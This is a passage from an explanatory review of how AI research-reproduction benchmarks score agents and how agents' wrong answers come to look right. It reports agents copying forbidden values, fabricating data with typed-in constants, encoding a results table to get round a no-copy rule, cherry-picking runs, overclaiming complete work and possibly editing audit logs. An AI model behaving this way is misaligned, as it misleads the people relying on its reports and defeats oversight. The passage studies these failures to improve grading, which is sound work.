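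PRBench's grading agent scores each run on four broad dimensions, with the same weights for every task: understanding of the method (5%), correctness of the code (30%), accuracy of the data (60%) and completeness of the required files (5%). A run is a full success only if each of the four scores is above 0.9.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.3-Codex model, averaged 78% for method, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness. Its overall score was

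0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 3.9 + 12.9 + 12.6 + 4.6 = 34.0%.

A quarter of those points came from describing the method and producing the requested files, which together carry only a tenth of the weight.

### Separate tasks of graded difficulty

Ye and colleagues split each ReplicationBench paper into separate tasks, between five and six on average, and give no credit for unfinished work on a task. An agent can still get credit for an easy task like the Gaia star count if it fails a hard one like the Abacus force calculation.

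Every point then stands for a result the agent got right, and code that merely looks correct earns nothing. The difficulty ratings are useful because they distinguish an agent that passes only tasks of a few minutes from one that also passes some of the week-long tasks, even if their totals are similar.

Averaging the tasks still requires a choice of weights. Suppose a paper has five tasks that would take an expert 1, 2, 5, 40 and 80 hours, and an agent passes the three shortest. Its score is 60% if the tasks count equally, but about 6% (8 of 128 hours) if they are weighted by expert time. Both percentages are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much of the paper the agent reproduced.

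All-or-nothing grading also hides partial success within a long task, as much as it does across a whole benchmark. An agent that reproduces a force calculation correctly except for a factor of two gets zero, the same score as an agent that submits a guess. When one task builds on another, the same early mistake can make an agent fail several tasks. A designer can prevent this by supplying the correct intermediate value for the later task, but then the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent can complete the whole analysis alone.

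### Ordered bands

In RECLAIM, the LLM judge places the attempt in the highest band that the evidence supports, rather than adding up points. Salunkhe and colleagues define the bands as follows.

| Score | What the judge must find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right experiment and a matching result, with a fixed seed or averaging where the result is random | Reproduced |
| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed | Reproduced |
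| 8 | A matching result, with minor problems that don't change the measured quantity | Reproduced |
| 7 | A near miss from the authors' own pipeline, or a match with an unresolved departure from the protocol | Partial |
| 6 | The right quantity, properly computed but clearly off target | Partial |
| 5 | An honest reconstruction of a missing evaluation procedure that gives a different result | Not reproduced |
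| 4 | A run that departs a long way from the experiment, or a rewritten method that the agent never checked | Not reproduced |
| 3 | The right experiment, which ran out of resources before giving a valid number | Not reproduced |
| 2 | Code that failed early or addressed the wrong task | Not reproduced |
| 1 | Little or no evidence of an attempt | Unverifiable |
| 0 | A breach of integrity, such as copying the published number | Disqualified |

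Every band from 8 upwards requires a matching result, so an agent that models and runs everything well but gets the wrong answer, as in the 65.5% example, would get at most a 7. Each band also has a plain meaning, unlike a total out of 100, so a 6 means that the agent measured the right thing but got the wrong result.

The order of the lower bands is debatable. A faithful experiment that ran out of computing time gets a 3, while an unchecked rewrite of the method can get a 4, even though the unfinished experiment may be better work.

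Averages of these scores can also mislead, because the bands are ranks and the steps between them don't represent equal progress. On the 34 papers whose authors released code, data and model weights, Muse Spark 1.2 averaged 5.47 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 5.29, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the papers and Muse Spark only 9. Averaging gives the step from 3 to 4 the same weight as the step from 7 to 8, although a paper counts as reproduced only if it scores at least 8.

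### Gates that an attempt must pass

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, use gates for new research rather than reproduction. They give an agent a scientific paper with its code and data, plus a scientist's unpublished idea for a follow-up study. The scientist is usually one of the paper's authors. The agent carries out the study and writes it up. There is no published answer to compare with, so the scientist lists conditions that a good follow-up must meet, and the agent sees them before it starts.

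The conditions form three gates. The integrity gate covers whether the paper is honest about the work behind it, the completeness gate covers the required files and records, and the sufficiency gate covers whether the science meets the scientist's standard. For each gate, the grader calculates the fraction of criteria that the submission meets:

p = criteria met / criteria in the gate.

Under strict grading, the submission passes a gate only if p = 1, and it must pass all three gates to count as valid. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, in which the submission passes a gate if p is at least 0.9.

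Nine agents each attempted 15 studies, and none of the 135 submissions passed all three gates. Twenty-one passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate. Results are considerably better under the looser grading, as those of the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show.

| Gate | Submissions that met every criterion | Submissions that met at least 90% |
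|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Completeness | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Much of the difference comes from the same arithmetic that made the nine black hole values hard to match all at once. Take 38 criteria, the median number in a PaperBenchX rubric, and suppose an agent meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With equal weights its average score would be 95%. The chance that it meets all 38 is

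0.95³⁸ = 0.14.

A strict gate would therefore fail this agent 86% of the time. If the gate required only 90% of the criteria (at least 35 of the 38), the agent would pass 88% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the strict gate, the agent would need to meet each criterion with probability 0.997.

Real criteria tend to be correlated, as the black hole values are, so the true chance would be above 14%. But a long list of requirements still gives an agent many ways to fail.

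Requiring a submission to pass all 38 criteria also gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a submission has met, and its errors are independent, a perfect submission has only a 68% chance (0.99³⁸) of passing them all. In a weighted average, the same errors would lower the score by about one point out of 100. Lee and colleagues reduce the risk by judging every submission four times and passing a criterion only if it passes in at least three of the four judgments. This guards mainly against wrongly passing a criterion, since a two–two tie counts as a failure.

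A strict gate also treats every criterion as essential, even those that matter little to the science. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, such as a missing timestamped plan or training log, while only 83 missed the scientific targets the scientist had set. Records matter for checking how an agent got its numbers, but the gate gives a submission with a missing log the same verdict as one with a failed experiment.

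Gates work best when they are few and each covers something indispensable. A result that matches the target and evidence that a computation produced it are obvious candidates. Minor documentation requirements can go into a weighted score without much loss.

### The gap between partial and full success

On PaperBenchX, the strongest agents earn more than half of the available points but fully reproduce few papers.

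| Agent | Average partial score | Full reproductions, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.96% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.24% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.47% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.78% | 7 |
| HY3 | 27.53% | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Together, the ten agents made 930 attempts, and 80 met the 90% threshold for full reproduction. Those 80 attempts came from only 22 tasks, and no agent fully reproduced any of the other 71.

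Agents scored lowest on validation, the last stage, averaging 42.91% compared with 62.73% for modeling and 61.83% for execution. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 53 (17.4%) became full reproductions. These 304 attempts averaged 58.37% on validation, so the typical one failed a large share of the checks on the result rather than narrowly missing full reproduction.

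One likely reason is that an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. On the edge coupler task, Kimi-K3 had the highest modeling score of any agent, 83.6%, but one of its main simulations returned "not a number". GPT-6 Astra completed every required run on the same task, but in one of them almost no light reached the chip. Both agents had built most of the simulation but had no usable result for that part of the paper.

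RECLAIM shows a similar gap on machine learning papers. For 33 of the papers, the agents had to train the model themselves because the papers came with code but no trained weights. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 6 or more on 23 of these papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 9. The two stronger agents ran the right experiment far more often, but much of their lead disappeared when the result also had to match. They fully reproduced 9 papers each, and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 5.

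### What partial scores are useful for

The best argument for partial credit is that it shows where an agent fails, which a zero for the whole task would not. PRBench's leading agent scored 78% for understanding the method and 21% for reproducing the data. Its difficulties begin when it has to turn the method into working code, so its developers would gain little by improving how it reads papers.

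However, stage scores show where a problem appears, not what caused it. A low validation score can come from a faulty analysis script or from a modeling error several steps earlier. To find causes, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it noticed an unmet requirement and continued without fixing it.

Partial scores also allow finer comparisons. Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven PaperBenchX papers, but their partial scores range from 40.78% to 52.52%. In *Into the Unknown*, every agent's final score is zero, but agents met between 44% (GLM-5.3) and 84% (GPT-6 Astra) of the direction-specific criteria.

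Small differences in score are less reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the PaperBenchX tasks, and UniPat AI used Claude Opus 5's submissions for those tasks when calculating Fable's score. Fable's deficit of less than one point against GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence about which model is better at the tasks Fable attempts.

The remaining argument for partial credit is that it helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each task and fully succeeds 1% of the time. All eight attempts will fail about 92% of the time, and all-or-nothing grading then gives the developer no reason to prefer one attempt to another. Partial scores would still distinguish the better failed attempts from the worse ones.

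This is plausible, but PaperBench, PaperBenchX, PRBench, RECLAIM and *Into the Unknown* all test finished agents, and none reports training an agent on its partial scores. Such training could also go wrong, because a model rewarded for code leaves might learn to write more code that looks right to a judge without getting better at obtaining results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out loopholes in rubrics as large as theirs.

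### Arbitrary weights

Nobody can derive the correct weights for a rubric from the paper being reproduced. Starace and colleagues accept that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid as theirs. The choice of weights can change a score substantially. Based on PRBench's published scores, its best agent would get 58.5% instead of 34% if the four dimensions had equal weights.

Rankings are less sensitive than scores to the choice of weights. Equal weights would leave PRBench's six agents in the same order, although the gap between Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.1. A more extreme weighting that counted only data accuracy would move DeepSeek V3.2 from fourth place to last.

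Designers can reduce the problems that weighting causes by fixing the weights before any agent runs and publishing the score for each part, as Qiu and colleagues do. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own. A ranking that holds under several reasonable sets of weights deserves some confidence, but the exact percentage means little without the rubric.

### Credit for easy steps

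A related complaint is that agents can earn points for work that brings them no closer to the result. On a PRBench task, an agent would score 10% for describing the method perfectly and producing all the requested files, even if its code was useless and every number was wrong. On PaperBench, agents from 2025 earned most of their credit without running anything successfully.

The simplest remedy is to give results more weight. PRBench gives 60% of the weight to data accuracy, and PaperBenchX appears to do something similar. The average score across PaperBenchX's ten agents is 49.26%, much closer to the validation average of 42.91% than to the averages for modeling and execution, which are about 62%. If the stage weights were the same in every task, validation would have to make up about two-thirds of the total weight. With that weighting, and the rest split evenly between modeling and execution,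 the agent in the earlier example would score 43% instead of 65.5%.

Another remedy is to make credit for one step depend on whether an earlier step passed. A run of the wrong experiment shouldn't earn much credit, even if the log shows that it finished successfully. PaperBench's rubrics list earlier requirements before later ones but don't record which depend on which, and Starace and colleagues suggest adding those dependencies. A grader could then withhold credit for a run whose code failed the relevant check.

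Early steps deserve some credit because some of them are hard and useful in their own right. The human experts in PaperBench, who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning, passed only 20.4% of the Execution requirements on their papers. A scientist might also find a correct simulation model useful even if it needs one more repair, as long as the grade makes clear that the repair is needed.

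### Scores that look like success rates

An agent's average score on a reproduction benchmark can be much higher than the share of papers it fully reproduces. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on PaperBenchX but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers, and PRBench's best agent scored 34% without fully reproducing any. If GPT-6 Astra's 13 full reproductions averaged 95%, its other 80 attempts averaged about 53%. The typical failure was a half-finished or partly wrong reproduction, which is difficult to recognize without checking it closely.

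The top of the scale can also mislead. In PaperBench, 100% means meeting every requirement in the rubric, and Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to score that high, because such code is often incomplete or buggy. Their human experts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work. The same score from an agent would match that group's best attempts under a time limit, but it would not mean the agent had reproduced 41.4% of the findings.

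PaperBenchX, PRBench and RECLAIM all report the number of full reproductions beside the partial score, which prevents most of this confusion. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's reproductions should look first at the number of full reproductions. Partial scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know which part of the work to improve.

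## How wrong answers come to look right

An agent that can't complete a reproduction will usually submit a number anyway, because the task asks for one. That number can look convincing. It may have the right units and a sensible size, and it often comes with working code and a report that describes the paper's method accurately. But the agent may have guessed or copied the number, simplified the method, invented the output, measured the wrong thing or simulated the wrong system.

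### Guesses after a failed computation

The simplest fallback answer is a guess. Experts who reviewed early ReplicationBench runs for Ye and colleagues occasionally found "best-guess fallback" values in the submissions. Some agents also described measurements they never made, for example claiming to have obtained a result by "visual inspection".

Agents often gave up with most of their time left. Each run could last six hours, but the median run took five minutes with OpenAI's o3 and two minutes with its smaller o4-mini. Those that did often cited a lack of computing power or called the task impossible, but Ye and colleagues judged these explanations incorrect.

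To find out how often a guess would pass, Ye and colleagues ran a no-computation baseline in which seven models answered every task without tools for running code. They averaged ten samples per paper, and the models matched between 1.8% and 8.3% of the target results.

Ye and colleagues call this a memorisation rate, because the papers may have been in the models' training data. Some matches could also be good guesses, since a model can use the physics to rule out most values. In either case, the number passes even though the model didn't compute it.

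A guessing rate of a few per cent matters when real scores are low. o4-mini scored 14% on the benchmark with its tools and 7% to 8% without them. The ratio of these scores doesn't give the share of its passes that were guesses, because it completed only 61% of the tasks in normal runs but had to answer all of them in the baseline without tools. Still, guessing could explain much more of o4-mini's score than of GPT-5's, which was 18% with tools and at most 2.5% without.

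### Values copied from the paper or a released file

A value copied from the paper passes under any tolerance because it matches the target exactly. ReplicationBench therefore hides its targets. A language model reads each paper in short passages and replaces the relevant numbers with placeholders, and a second check looks for values the first pass missed. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of masking by running the benchmark again with the numbers left in.

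| Model | Score with values hidden | Score with values visible | Answers matched without running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | 7.6–8.1% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | 7.1–8.0% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | 8.0–8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | 5.9–6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | 1.8–2.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 16% | 4.1–5.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 19% | 5.0–5.1% |

When the paper's values were visible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than doubled, although its instructions forbade using them and called this cheating. Three other models gained seven to nine points, and the remaining three lost two or three, about the normal variation in their scores. Ye and colleagues write that certain agents gained 15 to 20 points or more, but in their tables only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The scores with visible values come from a single run, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

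Copying was often another fallback, used only after an agent had failed at the task several times. After improving the prompts and masking the papers, Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in their final runs. Masking probably explains much of this improvement, because the written ban had not stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from copying values it could see. But masking can't stop a model from recalling a value it saw in training.

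Ten researchers whose papers are in ReplicationBench read individual runs by three models and had some concerns about cheating. They rated the runs on a four-point scale, on which 4 meant no sign of cheating and 3 meant minor concerns. The averages ranged from 3.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.85 for o3.

Even when the numbers in a paper are hidden, an agent can copy them from the authors' released files if they appear there. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues classified nine of the 400 pairings of agent and paper as cases where the agent repeated a number from the release instead of measuring it. All nine involved papers with released code. The benchmark gives a score of zero to runs that copy a result, and also to runs that present a hardcoded constant or a stand-in value as their result.

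### Simplified methods

A simplified method is harder to recognise than a guess because the agent still computes something. One PRBench task requires a standard calculation of nuclear structure, in which every proton and neutron moves in a field that the others create. The program must recalculate the field and the particles' states repeatedly until they are consistent. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that instead used a fixed field, which made the problem much easier to solve.

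The agent's total binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably close to the published values, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, far outside the task's tolerance of 0.5 million. The agent had left out a part of the calculation that strongly affects the individual particle energies but affects the binding energies and radii much less. A grader who checked only binding energies and radii might have passed the run.

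Simplifications can also spread from one step to the next. A ReplicationBench paper studies gas flowing out of galaxies by splitting lines in their light spectra into a narrow component and a broad one, and the broad one is of interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this split fairly well in the first task. The instructions for the next task were to reuse the split, but it wrote new code that fitted only one component to each line.

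The new code also labelled every galaxy as having no broad component. One of the paper's authors, who annotated the run for Ye and colleagues, noted that this gives the false impression that the agent had looked for one and found nothing. A later task combined quantities from the full split with those from the simplified fit. The code still produced values for the gas's mass and outflow rate, but they no longer described the broad component.

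Some substitutions are legitimate. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into software packages that would not install on the benchmark's computers. For one paper it rebuilt the package from source, rewrote a scoring program that used too much memory, and checked the new version against the original. For another, it replaced the package with its own untested version, and the LLM judge disqualified the run.

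Agents often skip this kind of check. The most common mistake Salunkhe and colleagues found was rewriting a method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. This was the main failure in 63 of the 400 pairings, and 38 of those 63 involved papers with no released code.

### Invented output

Fabrication goes further, because the submitted data don't come from the described calculation. Qiu and colleagues saw the same sequence in several PRBench tasks. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which crashes, runs too slowly or fails to converge. Instead of finding the cause, it fills the required data files using a simple formula, hardcoded values or a hand-fitted curve. The files have the right format, so a quick inspection reveals nothing wrong.

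The clearest example comes from a task on the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating how large numbers of interacting quantum particles behave. The method first builds up the system piece by piece and then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the solution. The agent's program had a function for each stage, but the sweeping function only repeated the build-up.

The scripts that drew the figures didn't use the simulation either. They generated smooth exponential curves from decay constants that the agent had typed in. In several key figures, the data differed from the reference values by orders of magnitude, so comparing the numbers was enough to fail them. Better constants would have made the fabrication harder to catch, and an agent could estimate some from the paper's figures.

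Some PRBench runs contained fabricated data even though the task instructions prohibit hardcoded results, which is further evidence that a written ban is weak protection. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many runs did this.

### The wrong dataset, model or metric

An agent can also run a real computation correctly but measure the wrong thing. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the main failure in 46 of RECLAIM's 400 pairings was running the wrong experiment. In another 38, the agent measured the wrong item from the authors' release. The logs of such a run look normal because the program finished and the reported number matches its output.

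Stronger agents were no better at avoiding the wrong item. Muse Spark 1.2 accounted for 15 of the 38 cases and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent overall, for 13. Inconsistencies in the published materials may have contributed, since for seven papers a released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper itself.

Notation can cause the same kind of error. In a PRBench task on the strong nuclear force, the original paper writes its equations in terms of the quark mass. The agent used a more modern version with a parameter written as the Greek letter kappa. It then read the paper's k as kappa, although k stood for the string tension, which describes the force that holds quarks together. The agent's program mixed the two formulations, each of which is valid by itself.

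Selective reporting can make poor results appear to match the published ones, even if every run is genuine. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, describes an evaluation by Owen (2026) in which agents did many nearly identical training runs. They submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the improvement they claimed remained after Owen removed the effect of improper selection.

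Those agents were trying to improve on existing methods, but the practice would work on a reproduction too. Suppose each run of a flawed method has a 2% chance of producing a result in the acceptance range. An agent that runs it 20 times has a 33% chance of getting at least one match (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the agent submits only a matching run, the grader sees a single successful experiment.

### A complete run of the wrong scientific model

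The most convincing failures come from simulations that run properly but represent the wrong physical system.

The edge coupler task in *PaperBenchX* is one example. The coupler is meant to work equally well for two polarisations, the directions in which light can vibrate. The agent must simulate 39 variants of it. GPT-6 Astra received full credit for execution but only 41.9% for validation. In one variant, the coupling for one polarisation was 0.0474, on a scale where 1 means all the light gets through.

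Claude Fable 5 scored much higher on the task overall, at 72.9%. But its coupler failed on the property it was designed to have, because the difference in loss between the two polarisations was above the allowed limit. A report that only listed completed simulations would not show this failure.

In another task, the agent must simulate two versions of an eight-element smartphone antenna system. Claude Opus 5 provided strong evidence that its calculations had converged. The software refined its grid five times for one version and seven times for the other, until the key results changed by less than 0.01 between passes. Each final grid had more than half a million cells. This shows that the software accurately solved the equations for the antenna the agent modeled, but not that this antenna matched the one in the paper.

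Antennas should reflect little power at their operating frequency, and the paper's central claim is about how well its antennas do this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both missed the required values at 3.45 gigahertz and failed the efficiency conditions. They still met several secondary criteria, including some for gain and isolation between elements, and scored 41.3% and 43.5%.

GPT-6 Astra's model listed one critical length among its parameters but never used it to build the antenna. Someone comparing the parameter list with the paper would find the length there and could easily assume that the model used it.

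Some agents' errors that Qiu and colleagues found in PRBench were even smaller. In a task on shaping laser pulses, the agent left out one command that reorders data before a mathematical transform. This shifted the pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, leaving almost no light in the part of the simulation that the agent saved. In another task, the agent reversed a condition and excluded the main ways an atom could lose an electron. Errors like these often produce no error message, and the agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause.

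Even a program's success message can be wrong. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a 65.5-hour trial with two agents that exposed more than a dozen faulty signals of success. One simulation exited normally after a fatal error in its input. A setup program would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that its checks had passed. The researchers then made it a rule to judge success from the files a run produced.

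### Mistakes and intent

The record of a run often shows what an agent did without showing why. The missing command in the laser task looks like an ordinary mistake, because the agent gained nothing from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly copied forbidden values on purpose, because it did so after trying and failing to compute them.

The agent also chose to type in the decay constants, but the files don't establish that it meant to deceive anyone. It could have used them as placeholders to test its plotting code and never replaced them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during a long run, which they call instruction drift. This would explain why an agent ignores a ban it read at the start, but it is an interpretation of the runs, and they report no experiment that tests it.

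The galaxy example is less clear. The agent may have fitted one component to save work, or it may have misunderstood the label. Ye and colleagues do describe some simplifications as intentional, because agents replaced the core method with a simpler one even when the task spelled out the complete procedure.

Graders will find it more practical to ask whether the agent disclosed what it did. An agent that reports using a fixed field has not misled anyone, even if its answer is wrong, but calling the same calculation a full reproduction is false, whatever the agent's reasons.

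### What agents report about their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response in which the agent claims an action or level of completion contradicted by evidence it already had. The definition requires no judgment about intent, and it applies whether or not the agent's answer is correct.

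They tested 12 models on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a code repository or a collection of mathematical proofs. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final responses in those incomplete runs divide as follows.

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete runs |
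|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The false claims also hid real failures. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file.

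These rates may not apply to reproduction. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But reproduction also involves long, tedious work that is much easier to claim than to do.

Training may encourage false claims if the people or programs that score a model's attempts can't tell finished work from a convincing report. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it. They note that OpenAI tried to reduce false claims in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

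RECLAIM provides direct evidence about reproduction. Its agents claimed 128 reproductions, and its judge confirmed 73, including at least eight that DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved but did not claim. The gap of 55 therefore understates the number of false claims. The separate figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 imply that the judge rejected at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half.

Missing reports may explain some of the unclaimed successes, since Salunkhe and colleagues obtained a readable self-assessment from only 359 of the 396 runs that started. A user who relied on the agents' reports would still have rejected some good reproductions and accepted many bad ones. MiniMax-M2.7's claims were especially unreliable, with at least 33 of 43 wrong.

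The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with an even worse result. Chen (2025) tested a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but Chen could not verify any of the successes.

### Why rare lucky matches matter

If only a small share of wrong attempts match the target result, a match might seem to be good evidence of a sound reproduction. That depends on how common sound attempts are. Suppose that a share s of all attempts are sound, that a sound attempt matches with probability m, and that an unsound one matches by luck with probability l. The share of matches that come from sound attempts is then

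s × m / (s × m + (1 − s) × l).

In this invented example, 90% of sound attempts match the published result and the rest miss because of random variation, while 8% of unsound attempts match by luck. The table compares two agents that each make 1,000 attempts.

| | 20% of attempts are sound | 5% of attempts are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound attempts that match | 180 | 45 |
| Unsound attempts that match | 64 | 76 |
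| Share of matches that are sound | 74% | 37% |

The grading is equally strict for both agents, but most of the weaker agent's matches are lucky because it makes many more unsound attempts. The same applies to hard tasks, where sound attempts are rare for every agent, so a match on a very hard task needs more scrutiny than one on an easy task.

The 8% figure is close to the highest rates in ReplicationBench's no-computation test, but real rates will vary by benchmark. A simplified method may get close to the target value more often than a blind guess, while an exact count of several hundred thousand stars is almost impossible to match by chance.

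The rate of lucky matches would have to fall from 8% to about 0.5% for 90% of the weaker agent's matches to be sound. A narrower tolerance would reduce lucky matches but also reject more sound attempts. Graders could instead require an attempt to match two separate results. If matches on the two are independent, the chance of matching both by luck is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, and the share of the weaker agent's matches that are sound rises from 37% to 87%. However, sound attempts would pass only 81% of the time instead of 90%.

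A second target doesn't prevent copying, because an agent that can copy one published value can usually copy two. To detect copying, the grader has to check how the agent produced the numbers.

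## Checking how the number was produced

A grader can find out where a number came from by rerunning the agent's code or following the records of the original run. Rerunning takes computing time, and following the records works only if the agent kept good ones. Both methods can miss errors in the science, so some graders also ask for evidence from inside the calculation.

### The clean rerun

PaperBench's clean rerun starts from a single script called `reproduce.sh`, which the agent must put at the top level of its repository. Starace and colleagues run the script on the new machine, and the judge then grades each result from the script, its log and the files the run produced. A results file left over from the agent's own session earns no credit. A repository without the script scores zero on every rubric leaf about execution or results.

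A grader can run the submitted script in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a standard software environment. This catches agents that reach an answer by typing commands one at a time and then submit a script that doesn't repeat what they did. Baek and Pradel (2026) used this check in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, where they asked agents for scripts that regenerate 60 tables from software engineering papers, using the papers' released code and data. OpenHands, a general coding agent, running with GPT-5.1, failed on 32 of the 60 tables because its script was missing, had a syntax error or crashed.

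*PaperBenchX* has a stricter protocol:

1. Record the submitted code and inputs, and delete every output the agent generated.
2. Refresh the software environment and restore only the submitted package.
3. Cut outbound network access and block access to the reference solution.
4. Run `reproduce.sh` within set time and memory limits, recording how long it took and whether it finished normally.
5. Freeze the new outputs so that nothing can change them.
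6. Grade only those outputs.

Deleting old outputs stops the agent from passing off a saved file as a new result, and cutting network access stops the script from downloading a result. In the last step, programs check properties such as file formats, units and tolerances, and an LLM judge assesses anything that needs scientific interpretation. The judge can use the agent's report to find a file, but the report can't replace a missing one. If the script crashes halfway, the files it produced can still earn credit.

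A clean rerun shows only that the code produces the number, since a simulation of the wrong system will give the same wrong answer on any machine.

The script may not compute anything. Baek and Pradel gave their agent, Artisan, the expected table as a guide while they were developing it. In one run, the agent had instructions not to put the table's text in the script, so it encoded the table as a string of characters for the script to decode. Such a script would pass any number of clean reruns. Baek and Pradel then replaced the table's digits with question marks, but the agent could still find the results in the files the original authors had released. When the only check on Artisan's work was a rerun, 21 of its 60 scripts copied those results.

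Baek and Pradel added a second check, in which an LLM judge reads each script that passes the rerun and sends copied results back to the agent. With this check, only two of the final scripts copied results, and the number of valid reproductions rose from 27 to 44. In a separate test on 90 scripts, the judge caught 27 of the 30 that copied results and wrongly rejected two of the 60 valid ones.

PaperBench may have a similar gap. It gives its judge the source code for grading code leaves, but not for grading result leaves. A program that prints hard-coded values could therefore pass a result leaf, although it should fail the code leaves for the same experiment.

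### What a rerun costs

A full rerun takes about as much computing as the experiment itself. This was easy for Starace and colleagues because their agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, far below the 12-hour limit. Scientific simulations can take much longer. The time limits for PaperBenchX's 12 public tasks add up to 214 hours for the agent's work and 203 hours for rerunning and grading it. Actual runs may be shorter, but evaluators have to plan for the full limits.

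A grader can save time by rerunning only the final analysis. Baek and Pradel accept scripts that start from the original authors' saved raw data, because some of the full experiments would take hundreds of hours. Half of their reference scripts work this way. Rerunning the analysis tests whether it gives the published table, but it can't reveal a mistake in how the original authors produced the raw data. If the agent produced the raw data, the grader also needs evidence that they came from a real run.

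*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) sets a stricter limit on the effort of checking. It defines a research agent as auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it, and an agent fails if the checker has to rerun experiments. That seems too strict for reproduction, because a rerun takes a lot of machine time but very little of a person's, and it is direct evidence that the code works. But for a simulation that takes a week, a grader needs a check that uses less computing time.

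### Auditing without a rerun

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues use an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and never rerun an experiment. The judge receives the claim, the rubric and a folder of evidence containing the commands the agent ran, their logs, the software versions and any changes to the original authors' code. The agent must cite the files that support each measurement in its report.

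The judge traces each number to the command that produced it. It writes and runs its own short programs to recompute metrics from the saved outputs, for example by counting a classifier's correct predictions. The whole audit takes minutes.

Recomputing a metric will catch a mistyped number, a wrong formula or a score calculated on the wrong part of the data. It can't show that the predictions came from the trained model, so the judge also needs the logs. Recomputing also depends on the agent saving its outputs, and RECLAIM's software deletes very large files from the agent's workspace before the audit.

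The judge records each problem as a flag with a type and a severity. Types include a number copied from the paper, a typed-in constant, a cherry-picked metric, an outdated output file and a result from the wrong dataset. An attempt with only low-severity flags can still count as a full reproduction, but one high-severity flag sets the score to zero. A short program applies this rule after the judge finishes, so a copied number can't score a 6 even if the rest of the work was good. The program also lowers any score of 6 or more to 1 if the judge found no evidence that the code ran.

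The program applies the penalty consistently, but the LLM still decides which flags are severe, so one mistaken flag can reduce a perfect reproduction's score to zero. High-severity flags affected 53 runs, few enough for a person to review each one before the zero became final.

A more serious weakness, which Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge, is that agents can edit the evidence. The agent has access to the folder with the command log and transcript throughout the run, and no check would detect a change. The judge has instructions to treat everything in the folder as unverified. This helps against a careless false report but less against a forged log, because the judge would compare the log with other files that the agent could also have changed.

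The obvious fix is to keep a second copy of the log where the agent can't access it. Graders could also use records that don't come from the agent. For example, RECLAIM already meters GPU time, so a training run that supposedly took three hours should have used three hours of the agent's allowance.

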